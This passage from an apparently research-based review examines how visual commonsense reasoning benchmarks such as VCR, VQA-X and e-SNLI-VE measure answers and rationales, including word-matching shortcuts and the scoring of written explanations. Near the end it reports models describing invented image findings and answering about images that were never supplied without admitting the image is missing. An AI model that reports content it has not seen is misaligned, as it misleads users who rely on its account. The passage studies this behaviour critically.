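The options-only scores are close to chance, so the matching worked as designed. The small excess may come from the rewritten tags, which sometimes produced sentences such as "person1 is kissing person1". Given the question as well as the options, but no image, BERT reached a joint score of 35.0%, more than five times the chance level.

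Without the image, models found it easier to choose rationales than answers. After subtracting the 25 points expected from guessing, text-only BERT achieved 72% of R2C's performance on answers and 93% on rationales. Removing the visual input from R2C itself had a similar effect on the validation set, where it lowered scores by 10.7 points on answers but only 4.0 on rationales. This contrasts with the first e-SNLI experiment, in which explanations were harder than labels to produce from partial input.

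Part of the reason is that, even without the image, the model choosing a rationale still has the correct answer, which describes the scene in words. A model given "they are robbing the bank" doesn't need the picture to prefer a rationale about a vault. The image does seem to contain useful information about the rationales. When R2C received the image and the rationale options but not the question or answer, it chose the right rationale 43.5% of the time, compared with 26.3% for BERT with the options alone. The comparison is rough because the two systems differ in other ways, but it suggests that the image became nearly redundant once the model had the question and answer.

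R2C also depended heavily on its language component. Replacing BERT with an older kind of word representation cut the joint score on the validation set from 43.1% to 18.3%. Removing vision cut it only to 33.8%.

Zellers and colleagues compared VCR with four other multiple-choice datasets about video, for which people had traditionally written the wrong answers. They trained BERT on each dataset without any visual input:

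| Dataset | Number of options | Options only | Question and options |
|---|---|---|---|
| TVQA (television clips) | 5 | 45.0% | 47.4% |
| MovieQA (films) | 5 | 33.8% | 35.4% |
| PororoQA (cartoons) | 5 | 43.1% | 47.4% |
| TGIFQA (animated GIFs) | 5 | 45.8% | 72.5% |
| VCR answers | 4 | 27.6% | 53.8% |
| VCR rationales | 4 | 26.3% | 64.1% |

In the first three datasets, BERT got nearly all of its score from the options, and the question added less than 5 points. In VCR, the options alone were almost useless, but adding the question raised the score by 26 points for answers, and adding the question and correct answer raised it by 38 for rationales. Adversarial matching therefore removed cues in the options themselves but left the fit between the query and the correct option as a cue.

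VCR is about 20 times the size of MovieQA, which complicates the comparison. When Zellers and colleagues trained BERT on a sample of VCR as small as MovieQA, its text-only score on answers fell to 39.9%, close to the 42.2% they estimated for a four-option version of MovieQA. Its score on rationales was still 50.9%. They suggested that the penalty for similarity had made the options too distinct. Among four very different rationales, some will look like better reasons for a given answer than others, whatever the image contains.

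Some of this text-only success is legitimate. Zellers and colleagues distinguish annotation artefacts from regularities in the world, such as fire hydrants usually being red. Knowing why people usually cry is part of common sense. But VCR's rationales are supposed to refer to evidence in the scene, which a model cannot check without the image.

Models that followed R2C had the same weakness. *Do Vision-Language Transformers Exhibit Visual Commonsense?* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2023) tested three models trained on large collections of captioned images. Removing the image lowered their scores by 14 to 15 points on answers and about 8 on rationales. Without the image, the strongest model, VILLA, had a joint score of 43.1% on the validation set, the same as R2C had with the image. Some of the progress on VCR therefore came from better handling of text.

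Li and colleagues also broke the link between the tags and the image regions by replacing the tags at random, so that a "table" might become a "person". The joint scores fell by only 0.1 to 1.1 points. The systems seem to have made little use of who or what each tag referred to, although many questions depend on telling several people apart.

### What the joint score adds

If success in one stage were independent of success in the other, the joint score would equal the product of the two separate scores. For R2C, 65.1% times 67.3% is 43.8%, and the reported joint score is 44.0%. The next table shows how often several systems chose the right rationale after a right answer and after a wrong one, calculated from their three published scores.

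| System | Right rationale after a right answer | Right rationale after a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| BERT, no image | 64.9% | 64.0% |
| R2C | 67.6% | 66.8% |
| VILLA | 78.9% | 78.0% |
| GPT-4, four worked examples | 76.5% | 72.5% |
| OV-Grounding, highest entry on the leaderboard | 93.0% | 90.7% |
| People | 93.4% | 88.9% |

R2C was almost as likely to choose the right rationale when its answer was wrong as when it was right. Li and colleagues observed the same pattern directly in the systems they tested, which chose the right rationale for about three quarters of their right answers and about three quarters of their wrong ones. For these systems, the joint score adds almost no information to the two separate scores.

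It also gives less protection against shortcuts than its low chance level suggests. A model can pass both stages by using a shortcut in each, and the text-only BERT's joint score was about three quarters of R2C's after subtracting chance from both. Ravishankara and Persad Maharaj (2025) nonetheless list VCR among the benchmarks designed to diagnose shortcut learning in *The Artificial Intelligence Cognitive Examination*, a survey of tests for models that handle images and text.

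The near-independence does not show that R2C answered without good reasons, because Zellers and colleagues trained its two stages separately and the second network had no access to whatever led the first to its answer. Supplying the correct answer weakens the connection further. If the first network misreads a scene, the second still receives the right reading in words, so the mistake need not affect its choice of reason. It is still a little surprising that the link is so weak, since blurry or confusing images might be expected to make both stages fail.

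For the same reason, Li and colleagues go too far when they conclude that correct answers paired with wrong rationales must have come from reasoning unlike a person's. A second network chose the rationales, and we can learn little about the first from its mistakes. Li and colleagues also tried a single network for both stages. This slightly improved accuracy, probably because the network had twice as much training data, but accuracy alone doesn't show whether the two choices became more closely connected.

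For the human figures, five workers answered 200 questions and a different five chose the rationales, with a majority vote deciding each response. So the 85.0% is not the score of people who answered a question and then justified their own answer. The 88.9% in the table corresponds to 16 of only 18 questions.

Each leaderboard submission contains rationale predictions under all four answers, so researchers could measure how often a system's preferred rationale changes when the answer changes. This would be a more informative test, because a system that picks the same rationale for "they are robbing the bank" and "he is protecting his daughter" is choosing a sentence that suits the scene, regardless of the answer it is meant to support.

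### Later results

The 2018 scores are now mainly of historical interest. In March 2023, Zellers tested GPT-4 with four worked examples, and it reached a joint score of 56.2%. In July 2024, an anonymous system on the leaderboard called OV-Grounding matched the human joint score of 85.0%, scoring 91.4% on answers and 92.8% on rationales. The human score is based on only 200 questions, so it has a margin of error of about 5 points either way.

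The systems near the top had much more help than GPT-4. *GPT4RoI* (2023) adapts a language model to answer questions about marked regions of an image and reports a joint score of 81.6%. Its developers trained the model on VCR's answer format because they could not reliably compare its free-form responses with the correct options. The model in *Omni-RGPT* (2025) also trained on VCR and scored 79.9% on the validation set. Training on VCR teaches a model about films and people, but also exposes it to any patterns the matching procedure left in the data.

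*Causal Debiasing for Visual Commonsense Reasoning* (2025) describes a method for reducing reliance on shortcuts. Adding it to an older system lowered the system's joint score on the ordinary validation set from 53.3% to 52.2%. The small drop could mean that shortcuts had contributed to the original score, but it could also mean that the method made the model slightly worse in general.

The latest standard results are no higher than those on the leaderboard. *Vision-Centric Activation and Coordination for Multimodal Large Language Models* (2025) reports validation scores of 89.2% on answers, 89.8% on rationales and 79.8% jointly. The leading general-purpose models of 2026 do not appear to have public scores on the three standard measures. They might well exceed 85%, but the training and validation questions and their correct options have been public for years, so a high validation score could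 partly reflect memorisation.

Kim, Cabral and colleagues (2026), in *MMCOMET*, tested newer models on a version of the task that withheld the correct answer from the rationale stage, so that models couldn't find the rationale by matching it to the answer. Without training on VCR, Qwen3-VL-8B chose the right rationale 65.3% of the time, Qwen3-VL-32B 72.1% and InternVL3-38B 73.8%. These figures are not comparable with QA→R, which supplies the answer. With no stated answer to justify, choosing a rationale becomes more like answering the question with a longer set of options.

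### Choosing a reason without writing one

The rationale stage can catch errors that the answer stage misses. In one item, R2C correctly chose the answer that person2 was about to say how cute person4's children were. The correct rationale was that person4 seemed to be showing person2 a photograph and person2 would want to be polite, but R2C chose one in which person4 was smiling at a crib. Zellers and colleagues took this as a sign that the model wrongly believed there was a crib in the room. Scoring only the answer would have given R2C full credit for the item, which the joint score correctly withheld. However, separate networks chose the answer and the rationale, so the one that chose the answer may not have made the same mistake.

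The wrong options also limit what this stage can measure. Most are good reasons for a different answer about a different image, so a model can reject them by noticing that they don't fit, without judging whether an argument is sound. VCR's matching procedure has no step that creates circular reasons, or reasons that describe the scene accurately but don't support the answer. People do write such reasons, as some of the e-SNLI explanations show.

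A few items come closer to testing the quality of an argument. In the bank item, all four rationales concern banks or robberies. One is that robbers sometimes hold a gun in the air to get attention, which may be true but doesn't show that this room is a bank. R2C gave that option 5% and the correct one, which cites the vault, 49%. It gave 11% to another option, that a room with barred windows and a counter usually resembles a bank. That may be as good a reason as the vault, depending on what is visible in the picture, but a model that chose it for good reasons would get no credit.

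Choosing a rationale is therefore evidence of plausibility, meaning that a model can recognise a reason a person found convincing. It is only weak evidence that the model could have produced the reason, since recognising a good sentence among four is easier than writing one. It is not evidence of faithfulness, because the sentence records why a crowd worker believed the answer. Some researchers have since turned VCR into a writing task. For example, Yuan, Fang and colleagues had a model write both the answer and the explanation in *Generative Visual Commonsense Answering and Explaining with Generative Scene Graph Constructing* (2025). This brings back the problem of grading free text, which the multiple-choice format had avoided.

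## Word-matching shortcuts in Visual Commonsense Reasoning

Adversarial matching balanced how often each response in VCR is correct, but not how closely it matches the wording of the question. People tend to repeat a question's words when they answer in a full sentence. The wrong options are answers to other questions, so they are less likely to repeat those words.

Ye and Kovashka (2021), in *A Case Study of the Shortcut Effects in Visual Commonsense Reasoning*, give an example question about what person1 thinks of person2's dress. The correct answer, that person1 thinks person2 looks stunning in her dress, repeats both person tags and the word "dress" from the question. None of the wrong options mentions a dress, and one is "She does not approve." A model could find the correct answer by counting the words each option shares with the question, without using the picture.

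Ye and Kovashka measured how often a model could find the correct option by matching person tags alone. The correct option had the most matching tags in 67.8% of answer items and 65.2% of rationale items. When choosing a rationale, a model can match its tags against those in the correct answer as well as the question.

Wang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Dataset Bias Mitigation in Multiple-Choice Visual Question Answering and Beyond*, turned this pattern into a rule that needs no training and picks the option that shares the most entities with the question. It got 66.15% of answers and 63.04% of rationales right. A mix of similar rules scored 66.3% and 66.0%, which multiply to a joint score of 43.7%. R2C, which used the images and more than 200,000 training examples, had a slightly lower joint score of 43.1% on the validation set.

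This untrained mix of rules did about as well as R2C, although Ravishankara and Persad Maharaj write that the joint score's 6.25% chance level makes exploiting shortcuts "extremely unlikely".

The exact scores of these rules are hard to reconcile with some other results. A model trained on the text could learn the same rule, but Zellers and colleagues' BERT got only 53.9% of answers right without the image. Wang and colleagues' own text-only model got 67.2%. The systems represent the tags differently, with some replacing "person1" with a neutral name, and this may explain part of the difference.

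Wang and colleagues also trained a model on the options alone. It chose the correct answer 51.8% of the time and the correct rationale 58.4% of the time, while the BERT model that Zellers and colleagues had trained on the options alone scored close to chance. The newer model may have compared the four options with one another. The wrong options resemble each other slightly more than they resemble the correct one, so the correct option can stand out.

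The overlap is mostly with the question rather than the image. In 66.3% of answer items, the correct option shared more words and phrases with the question than any wrong option did, while a wrong option shared the most in 29.2%. When Wang and colleagues counted matches with the names of objects in the image, the correct option had the most in 42.8% of items and a wrong option had the most in 40.2%.

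### Swapping tags and hiding words

These counts show that a shortcut is available, but not that models use it. To find out, Ye and Kovashka altered the validation items and tested R2C and three later systems, HGL, TAB-VCR and B2T2.

One test replaced the tags in the correct option with pronouns. In the wrong options, it replaced pronouns and other people's tags with the tag from the question. The other test hid one word in each option. The table shows both versions of an item that asks where person2 is going.

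| Option | Original | Tags swapped | One word hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (correct) | person2 is going into the store. | He is going into the store. | (hidden) is going into the store. |
| B | person2 is getting into a carriage. | No change | person2 is getting into a (hidden). |
| C | person1 is going to the bathroom. | person2 is going to the bathroom. | (hidden) is going to the bathroom. |
| D | person1 is going outside to play after the conversation with person2 is over. | No change | person1 is (hidden) outside to play after the conversation with person2 is over. |

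R2C chose the store in the original item and the bathroom after the swap. It also chose a wrong option when the words were hidden. The next table shows percentage accuracy before and after each change. The swap results cover the 16,154 questions that mention one person, about 61% of the validation set.

| Change | Stage | B2T2 | HGL | R2C | TAB-VCR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tags swapped | Answers | 69.9 → 63.3 | 69.8 → 66.1 | 64.5 → 58.5 | 70.5 → 65.4 |
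| Tags swapped | Rationales | 69.1 → 64.9 | 70.8 → 64.5 | 67.8 → 62.0 | 72.4 → 66.3 |
| One word hidden | Answers | 68.5 → 37.0 | 69.4 → 54.5 | 63.8 → 49.8 | 69.9 → 54.9 |
| One word hidden | Rationales | 68.5 → 34.7 | 70.6 → 51.6 | 67.2 → 47.0 | 72.2 → 53.9 |

Swapping the tags lowered accuracy by an average of about 5 points on answers and 6 on rationales. On 3,657 questions about groups, the average losses were only about 2 points on answers and 1 on rationales. Ye and Kovashka suggest that workers often wrote "they" instead of listing everyone in a group, so the correct and wrong options already looked alike.

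Ye and Kovashka designed the swap to leave the meaning almost unchanged, but it can also remove a valid reason to reject a wrong option. A model can reject "person1 is going to the bathroom" because it doesn't answer a question about person2. Once the option is about person2, the model needs the picture to rule it out. So some of the accuracy that models lost may have come from understanding whom the question was about.

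Three larger models also kept most of their accuracy when Wang and colleagues made the same kind of swap. Their scores on answers ranged from 75.5% to 78.3% before the swap and from 71.1% to 75.4% after it. The most accurate matching rule fell much further, from 66.3% to 49.8%, so these models were using more than repeated tags.

To choose which words to hide, Ye and Kovashka used a trained copy of B2T2 and the answer key. They hid each word in turn and kept the choice that maximised

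−C log P_i − (1 − C) log(1 − P_i)

Here P_i is B2T2's estimate of the probability that the option is correct when word *i* is hidden, and C is 1 for the correct option and 0 for a wrong one. The formula picks the word that, when hidden, gives the correct option its lowest estimated probability or a wrong option its highest.

Hiding these words lowered B2T2's accuracy by 32 points on answers and 34 on rationales. These were the largest losses, as expected, because a copy of B2T2 had selected the words. The other three systems lost 14 to 15 points on answers and 18 to 20 on rationales.

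Ye and Kovashka argue that one word should not matter so much when answers average about 8 words and rationales about 16. However, their procedure looked in all four options for the word that was most damaging to hide, and hiding it could change the meaning. Without the word "carriage", option B is much harder to rule out from the picture. The procedure also hid "not" 24% of the times it appeared.

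Person tags made up about 26% of the hidden words, by far the largest share, which supports the idea that the systems relied on them. Ye and Kovashka also emphasise that many of the others were pronouns and function words. But the 20 most common hidden words made up only 45% of the total, and many of the rest, like "carriage", must have mattered to the meaning.

A related test kept only the words that the procedure ranked as most important. With three words per option, R2C got 65.9% of answers right, compared with 63.8% with full sentences. Ye and Kovashka concluded that models base their decisions on very little evidence. More likely, R2C improved because the procedure used the answer key to choose the words, so the words it kept contained clues to the correct option. On rationales, R2C scored only 44.5% with three words.

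### Retraining on altered items

Altered items might also lower accuracy simply because they are unfamiliar. To address this, Ye and Kovashka retrained B2T2 in several ways. The table gives its accuracy on answers. The column for ordinary items covers the whole validation set, while the column for swapped tags covers only the questions about one person, so the figures can be compared within a column but not across a row.

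| Training | Ordinary items | Tags swapped | One word hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary items only | 68.5% | 63.3% | 37.0% |
| Added items with swapped tags | 67.0% | 78.8% | 31.6% |
| Added items with the chosen words hidden | 64.4% | 57.3% | 81.4% |
| Random 5% of words hidden | 69.3% | 63.9% | 48.8% |
| Random words hidden, from 30% downwards | 69.9% | 65.9% | 54.5% |

After training on items with swapped tags, B2T2 scored 78.8% on such items, while the ordinary B2T2 had scored 69.9% on the original versions of the same questions. The swap had created a new shortcut, because pronouns now indicated the correct option and matching tags indicated the wrong ones. Hiding chosen words created an even stronger shortcut, because the choice of word depended on whether the option was correct. Training on either kind of altered item lowered accuracy on ordinary items and on items altered the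 other way.

The last row shows Ye and Kovashka's proposed repair, which they call curriculum masking. During training, they hid random words in the options, regardless of which option was correct. The share of hidden words started at 30% and fell according to

share = 0.30 × e^(−0.00005 × step)

The share of hidden words fell to about 2.5% by the end of the 50,000 training steps, so the model trained first on sentences with many words missing and later on nearly complete ones. It improved on both ordinary and altered items. Ye and Kovashka took this as evidence that shortcuts are a separate problem from unfamiliar data, since adapting the model to the altered items had made it worse on ordinary ones.

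This argument is more convincing for swapped tags than for hidden words. An option with swapped tags is still an ordinary sentence with familiar words, whereas the original models had seen no blanks in their VCR training. Hiding a random 5% of words during training raised accuracy by 11.8 points on items with hidden words but by only 0.6 on items with swapped tags. Much of the original loss from hidden words may therefore have come from the models' unfamiliarity with blanks. Some may also have come from choosing words that were especially important to the original B2T2.

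Curriculum masking leaves the shortcut in the training and test items. It may make models rely on the shortcut less, but the evidence is limited. On answers, the retrained model gained 2.6 points on items with swapped tags and 1.4 on ordinary items, so some of the improvement was probably general. On rationales, it gained 1.7 points on swapped items and 2.1 on ordinary ones, which does not suggest that it relied less on the tags.

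### Choosing a rationale without the question

Li, Guo and colleagues (2022), in *Joint Answering and Explanation for Visual Commonsense Reasoning*, tested whether the rationale stage needs the question. They gave models the image, the correct answer and the four rationales, but not the question. Accuracy fell only from 67.2% to 66.3% for R2C, from 70.6% to 69.8% for HGL, and from 70.5% to 70.4% for another system, CCN.

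The rationale stage is supposed to test whether a model can tell why an answer is right for a particular question. These systems scored almost as well without the question, so their scores can't have depended much on how the rationale connected the answer to the question. They needed only to pick the rationale that best matched the answer, and shared words are an easy way to do that. In an example from Li and colleagues, the correct rationale repeats two person tags and the word "speaking" from the answer.

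The small drop when the question is left out is compatible with real judgement as well as with word matching. The answer "person1 thinks person2 looks stunning in her dress" already implies the question, so a person could judge whether a reason supports that answer without seeing the question.

Removing other inputs gives stronger evidence of a textual shortcut. Li and colleagues (2023) studied models trained on captioned images. Accuracy on rationales fell by about 20 points when they removed both the question and the answer, and by about 8 when they removed the image. These models depended much more on how well a rationale fit the question and answer than on the image.

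In the 2022 paper, Li and colleagues also tested the systems on different wording, using an online paraphrasing tool to replace some nouns and verbs in the questions, answers and rationales with synonyms. This should make little difference to a model that judges reasons by their meaning, but accuracy on rationales fell from 67.2% to 54.7% for R2C, from 70.6% to 56.5% for CCN, and from 72.2% to 60.5% for TAB-VCR. Accuracy on answers fell by a similar amount, 11 to 14 points.

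However, the tool sometimes changed the meaning, as when it replaced "He's about to start singing" with "He's around to begin singing". In the same item, it changed "getting ready" to "getting prepared" in both the question and the rationale, so the two still matched. The test therefore measures sensitivity to wording in general, and only partly a dependence on repeated words.

Unfamiliar vocabulary also explains some of the loss. Training the systems' language component further on the rewritten text recovered about 4 to 6 points on rationales. Human scores on the rewritten items would help show how much of the remaining loss came from bad paraphrases.

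Even with these reservations, a high score in the rationale stage is weak evidence that a model can judge a justification, because a model that matched the rationale to the wording of the answer would also score well without understanding the reasons.

### Repairs

Li and colleagues attributed the problem to training separate networks for answers and rationales, and they tried to couple the two by adding a third network that receives the question and the correct rationale and chooses the answer. The answer network learns to match the third network's probabilities, and the rationale network learns to represent the correct option similarly to the third network. The third network is not used in testing.

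Coupling raised R2C's joint score on the validation set from 43.1% to 45.9%. The three strongest of the five systems gained less, and UNITER, a model trained on captioned images, improved only from 57.5% to 57.7%. There is little sign that coupling removed the shortcut. R2C still lost 11.9 points on paraphrased rationales, down from 12.5, and TAB-VCR still lost about 12. Li and colleagues did not repeat the question-removal test on the coupled systems.

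The choices of answer and rationale also remained almost independent. Multiplying the coupled R2C's separate scores, 66.2% and 69.1%, gives 45.7%, close to its actual joint score of 45.9%. Training with the third network may even have led the others to match words. Given the correct rationale, the third network chose the right answer about 93% of the time, slightly more often than people did without the rationale. It could do this by picking the answer that shares the most words with the rationale.

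Wang and colleagues instead changed the data, having ChatGPT rewrite the wrong options to suit the scene, resemble the correct option and share about as many words with the question as it did, while still being wrong. The rewriting removed most of the imbalance in repeated words. In a test set that includes rewritten options, the correct option had the most words in common with the question in 43.9% of items, and a wrong option did in 41.1%.

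The rewriting left other textual cues. Text-only models retrained on the rewritten data still got 62.0% of answers and 63.9% of rationales right, down from 67.2% and 69.4%. Some of this success may reflect ordinary common sense, but the rewriting may also have added artefacts. Chandak and colleagues suspected that language models introduce artefacts when they write wrong options.

*Causal Debiasing for Visual Commonsense Reasoning* filters the items instead of rewriting them. Its two VCR-OOD ("out of distribution") test sets leave out items in which the correct answer shares words with the question, or the correct rationale shares words with the question or answer. One set, with 1,045 items, also balances common and rare answer words across question types, and the other, with 1,687, balances them across image types.

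On the set balanced by question, R2C had a joint score of 9.7%, not far above chance, and the best of five existing systems scored 15.7%. These scores aren't directly comparable with those on ordinary VCR, because the systems trained on only 10,000 examples instead of about 213,000. Li and colleagues' coupled system scored 14.7%, the same as HGL, although it leads HGL by 2.7 points on ordinary VCR.

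R2C chose the correct rationale in 44.4% of items with shared words and 30.9% of those without. The gap was smaller for correct answers (36.9% and 31.3%). Word overlap therefore seems to help more with rationales than with answers, although the items without it may also be harder for other reasons.

VCR-OOD measures how much models depend on the shortcut but does not remove it from ordinary VCR. The filter looks for shared words, so a correct option could still stand out by using synonyms. The debiasing method proposed with VCR-OOD raised the best existing system's joint score on the set balanced by question from 15.7% to 18.4%, but slightly reduced performance on ordinary VCR. Part of the method uses mismatched images to make models rely more on the picture. However, the printed formula rewards a model for choosing the correct answer despite the wrong picture, which would have the opposite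 effect, so it may be a misprint.

Kim and colleagues withheld the answer from the rationale stage, but this removed only one source of overlap, because a model can still match a rationale to the wording of the question. They give no scores for the same models with the answer supplied, so the experiment does not measure how much the answer's wording had helped. It also does not show that word matching has stopped. Comparing scores with and without the answer would still be hard to interpret, because supplying the answer also gives a model the claim that the rationale has to justify.

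## Explanations that models write about images

A model that has to write its own rationale can't choose it from four options by matching words. *Generating Rationales in Visual Question Answering* (Ayyubi, Tanjim and colleagues, 2020) tested this kind of model on VCR. It connected ViLBERT, a model that handles images and text, to GPT-2, which wrote a rationale for the answer ViLBERT had chosen. Three judges compared 100 pairs of rationales, and in 62% to 71% of cases they preferred the one from a system that trained the two models together. However, a preference doesn't show that either rationale was good. The system without joint training wrote an easily beaten rationale for a picture of military officers, "Avon is about to cross the range to save Osiris".

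### Datasets of written explanations

Later work mostly uses three datasets: VCR, VQA-X and e-SNLI-VE. This work uses the correct rationales in VCR as training examples. VQA-X adds human explanations to about 33,000 questions and answers about everyday photographs. The premises in e-SNLI are photo captions, and e-SNLI-VE replaces each one with the photo while keeping the hypothesis, label and explanation.

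Many VQA-X explanations are easy to guess from the answer. If a woman in a picture is "surfing", then "because she is riding a wave on a surfboard" will almost always be a correct explanation. Kayser and colleagues (2021) point out in *e-ViL* that a stock explanation like this fails only when the picture is unusual, for instance if a dog is on the board.

The main problem with e-SNLI-VE is wrong labels, which occur because a photo shows more than its caption describes. For example, the caption "A man and woman getting married" doesn't specify whether the couple are inside a church, so SNLI labels the hypothesis that they are as neutral. The photo shows them outdoors, which makes the hypothesis false. Kayser and colleagues checked 535 items by hand and found that 38.6% of the neutral labels were wrong.

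The researchers paid workers to relabel the neutral items in the validation and test sets, and the workers changed 39% of them. For the much larger training set, the researchers used an automatic filter that compared each hypothesis with all five captions of its photo. The filter lowered the error rate among neutral labels only to 24% on hand-checked items, or 30% measured against the relabelled validation set. Some of the remaining disagreement is a matter of interpretation. When three of the researchers labelled 100 items independently, all three agreed on only 54.

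Many of the explanations also referred to the missing caption. One noted that "child" is a synonym for "young girl", which makes no sense to someone who sees only the photo. Before filtering, Kayser and colleagues judged 36% of the explanations incorrect. In the finished dataset, raters still thought about 17% of the human explanations failed to justify the label, compared with 9% in VQA-X and 12% in VCR.

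### Judging the same explanations with and without the image

Marasović, Bhagavatula and colleagues (2020), in *Natural Language Rationales with Full-Stack Visual Reasoning*, measured how well a model could explain images it had not seen. They trained GPT-2 to write a rationale from the question and its correct answer, or the hypothesis and its label. Crowd workers then judged whether each rationale supported the answer, once with the image and once without it.

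The test covered VCR, VQA-E and an earlier version of e-SNLI-VE. VQA-E's explanations were derived automatically from image captions. Marasović and colleagues left out e-SNLI-VE's neutral items because so many of their labels were wrong. The table shows the percentage of favourable judgements. The last two columns are for judgements made with the image.

| Dataset | Text-only GPT-2, judged with image | Text-only GPT-2, judged without image | Difference | Best model with visual input | Human rationales |
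|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VCR | 53.1 | 70.6 | 17.5 | 60.9 | 87.2 |
| e-SNLI-VE, contradiction | 46.8 | 74.5 | 27.6 | 61.0 | 80.8 |
| e-SNLI-VE, entailment | 46.8 | 46.3 | −0.5 | 38.1 | 77.0 |
| VQA-E | 47.2 | 68.3 | 21.1 | 63.3 | 66.5 |

The first column of figures is the credit a model can earn without vision, which is about half of the maximum. The difference column is the extra credit graders give when they can't check the picture. Seeing the image let graders catch details that GPT-2 had made up, rather than just making them stricter overall, since their ratings of the human rationales changed by less than 4 points between the two rounds.

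Marasović and colleagues took the drop as confirmation that a text-only model can't produce visually plausible rationales from cues in the wording, which seems too strong a conclusion. On VCR, the text-only model still scored 87% as high as the best model with visual input, and with only about 250 items per dataset, a gap of a few points could be chance. The text-only score was high partly because GPT-2 received the correct answer, which describes some of the scene. VCR's multiple-choice rationale stage also supplies the correct answer.

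The entailment results were low in both rounds, and adding visual input made them worse. Marasović and colleagues blame the borrowed explanations. In one item, the hypothesis is that a dog plays with a tennis ball, and the human rationale is "A dog jumping is how he plays". The word "jumping" came from the caption. Training on such examples teaches a model to mention details from captions it never receives.

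The workers also judged whether each rationale mentioned anything unrelated to the image. On VCR, they found such content in 39% of their judgements of the text-only model's rationales, compared with 8% for the human ones. By asking this question separately, evaluators can distinguish rationales that argue weakly from those that describe things not in the image.

### The e-ViL joint score

Kayser and colleagues built e-ViL to compare models on VQA-X, e-SNLI-VE and VCR using the same procedure. For each model and dataset, they sampled 300 items that the model had answered correctly. Raters first answered the question themselves, and the researchers discarded the ratings of anyone who got it wrong. The raters then decided whether the explanation justified the answer, given the image. A "yes" scored 1, a "weak yes" 2/3, a "weak no" 1/3 and a "no" 0. Three people rated each explanation, and its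 score was the average of their ratings.

The joint score is

S_O = S_T × S_E

Here S_T is the task score, usually accuracy, and S_E is the average rating of the explanations for correct answers. Multiplying them is equivalent to averaging over every test item and giving zero to any explanation of a wrong answer. Kayser and colleagues leave those explanations unrated because they assume for simplicity that an explanation of a wrong answer is always wrong.

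Two quite different models can get the same joint score, as in this invented example:

| Model | Correct answers | Average rating of their explanations | Joint score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80 of 100 | 0.60 | 0.80 × 0.60 = 0.48 |
| B | 60 of 100 | 0.80 | 0.60 × 0.80 = 0.48 |

Model A answers more questions correctly, while model B explains its correct answers better. Someone who only needs answers should choose A. The joint score alone doesn't distinguish the two models, so benchmarks should also report answer accuracy and the quality of explanations for correct answers separately.

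Something close to this happened on VQA-X. A system called FME scored 75.5% on the task and 63.2 on its explanations, for a joint score of 47.7. Another, RVT, scored 68.6% and 67.1, for a joint score of 46.0. RVT wrote its explanations with GPT-2, and its only information about the picture was a list of the objects in it. Kayser and colleagues attribute its good ratings to GPT-2's ability to write convincing explanations "without much anchoring on the image". Still, across the three datasets, raters marked RVT's explanations as untrue to the image about as often as FME's (20.4% and 21.8%), so convincing writing doesn't fully account for RVT's higher explanation score.

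Another weakness of the comparison is that each model's explanations come only from the questions it got right, so a weaker model may be explaining easier items. Although these answers were all correct, raters marked about a fifth of the explanations on each dataset as untrue to the image.

Human ratings are expensive, and later papers have often kept the joint-score formula but changed its inputs. Yuan and colleagues list two systems that nearly tie on VCR. OFA-X has a task score of 71.2% and an explanation score of 32.4, for a joint score of 23.0, while UMAE has 56.6% and 40.2, for a joint score of 22.8. These explanation scores match an automatic formula that combines measures of shared phrases with BERTScore, a measure of similarity in meaning. Kayser and colleagues had used this automatic formula only to tune their models. On VCR, none of the ten automatic measures they tested had a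 correlation above 0.14 with human ratings, so the near-tie between OFA-X and UMAE gives little evidence about which explains better. Their scores also can't be compared with the original results, because e-UG, the best system in the first e-ViL comparison, scored 65.1 on VCR explanations with human raters but 27.6 with the automatic formula.

### Correct diagnoses with wrong descriptions

Doctors have checked whether a more capable model's correct answers come with correct reasons. In *Hidden flaws behind expert-level accuracy of multimodal GPT-4 vision in medicine*, Jin, Chen and colleagues (2024) gave GPT-4V, an early version of GPT-4 that accepted images, 207 questions from a picture quiz in the *New England Journal of Medicine*. They asked it to describe the image, recall relevant medical knowledge and reason step by step to one of five answers. A physician from the relevant specialty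 graded each part as correct, partially correct or incorrect, using the journal's explanation as a guide.

GPT-4V answered 81.6% of the questions correctly, while physicians without reference material answered 77.8%, a difference that could be due to chance. But 35.5% of GPT-4V's correct answers had at least one flaw in the explanation. The image description was flawed for 27.2% of the correct answers, the reasoning for 12.4% and the medical knowledge for 8.9%. GPT-4V gave both a correct answer and a flawless explanation for about 53% of the questions.

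Not all of these flaws were serious. In one case, GPT-4V correctly identified malignant syphilis from several signs but didn't recognise that two skin lesions, shown from different angles, had the same cause. The grading was also uncertain. A second physician graded 34 of the questions, and agreement was weakest on the image descriptions, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.47 (0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect). Physicians who answered more questions correctly tended to find more flaws, so weaker graders may have missed some.

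Newer models are more accurate, but they can often answer this kind of question without the picture. In *The Illusion of Readiness*, Gu, Fu and colleagues (2025) tested models on questions from the same journal. GPT-5 scored 80.9% with images and 67.6% without. On 175 questions that clinicians agreed required the image, it still scored 37.7% without it, compared with 20% by chance. It seems to have used clues in the answer options, because its score fell to exactly 20% when the researchers replaced all the wrong options with irrelevant ones.

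Gu and colleagues' manual audit also found correct answers with invented visual findings. These models do use images, however. For 40 questions, Gu and colleagues substituted a picture that made one of the wrong options correct. GPT-5's accuracy fell from 83.3% to 51.7%, which they interpret as a sign that it relies on shallow associations between pictures and answers. But a model that ignored the picture would have kept its old answers and got nearly all of these questions wrong, whereas GPT-5 changed to the new correct answer about half the time. Some of its errors may also have occurred because the substitute images were harder to read.

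Models still often misread images in their written reasoning. Two medical experts checked 202 reasoning steps for *Medical thinking with multiple images* (2026) and found errors in 44. Of these errors, 77% were misreadings of an image. The models' accuracy improved substantially when they also received expert-written descriptions of the images.

Results from Japan's radiology board examination suggest uneven progress. In *Assessing accuracy and legitimacy of multimodal large language models*, OpenAI's o3 scored 72% with images and 67% without, not a significant difference. *AI achieves board-level performance on the Japan diagnostic radiology board examination* reports that GPT-5.1 also did not benefit significantly from the images. Gemini 3 Pro did better, and raters gave few low marks to its descriptions of the images. This suggests that it based them on the images instead of inferring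 the contents from the questions.

### Explaining images that were never supplied

In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) asked models 200 questions that each referred to an image, without attaching one. They counted a response as a "mirage" if it neither mentioned the missing image nor expressed any uncertainty. On average, the models, including GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, produced mirages more than 60% of the time. Adding a common instruction to base statements on the visual evidence raised the rate to between 90% and 100% for most models.

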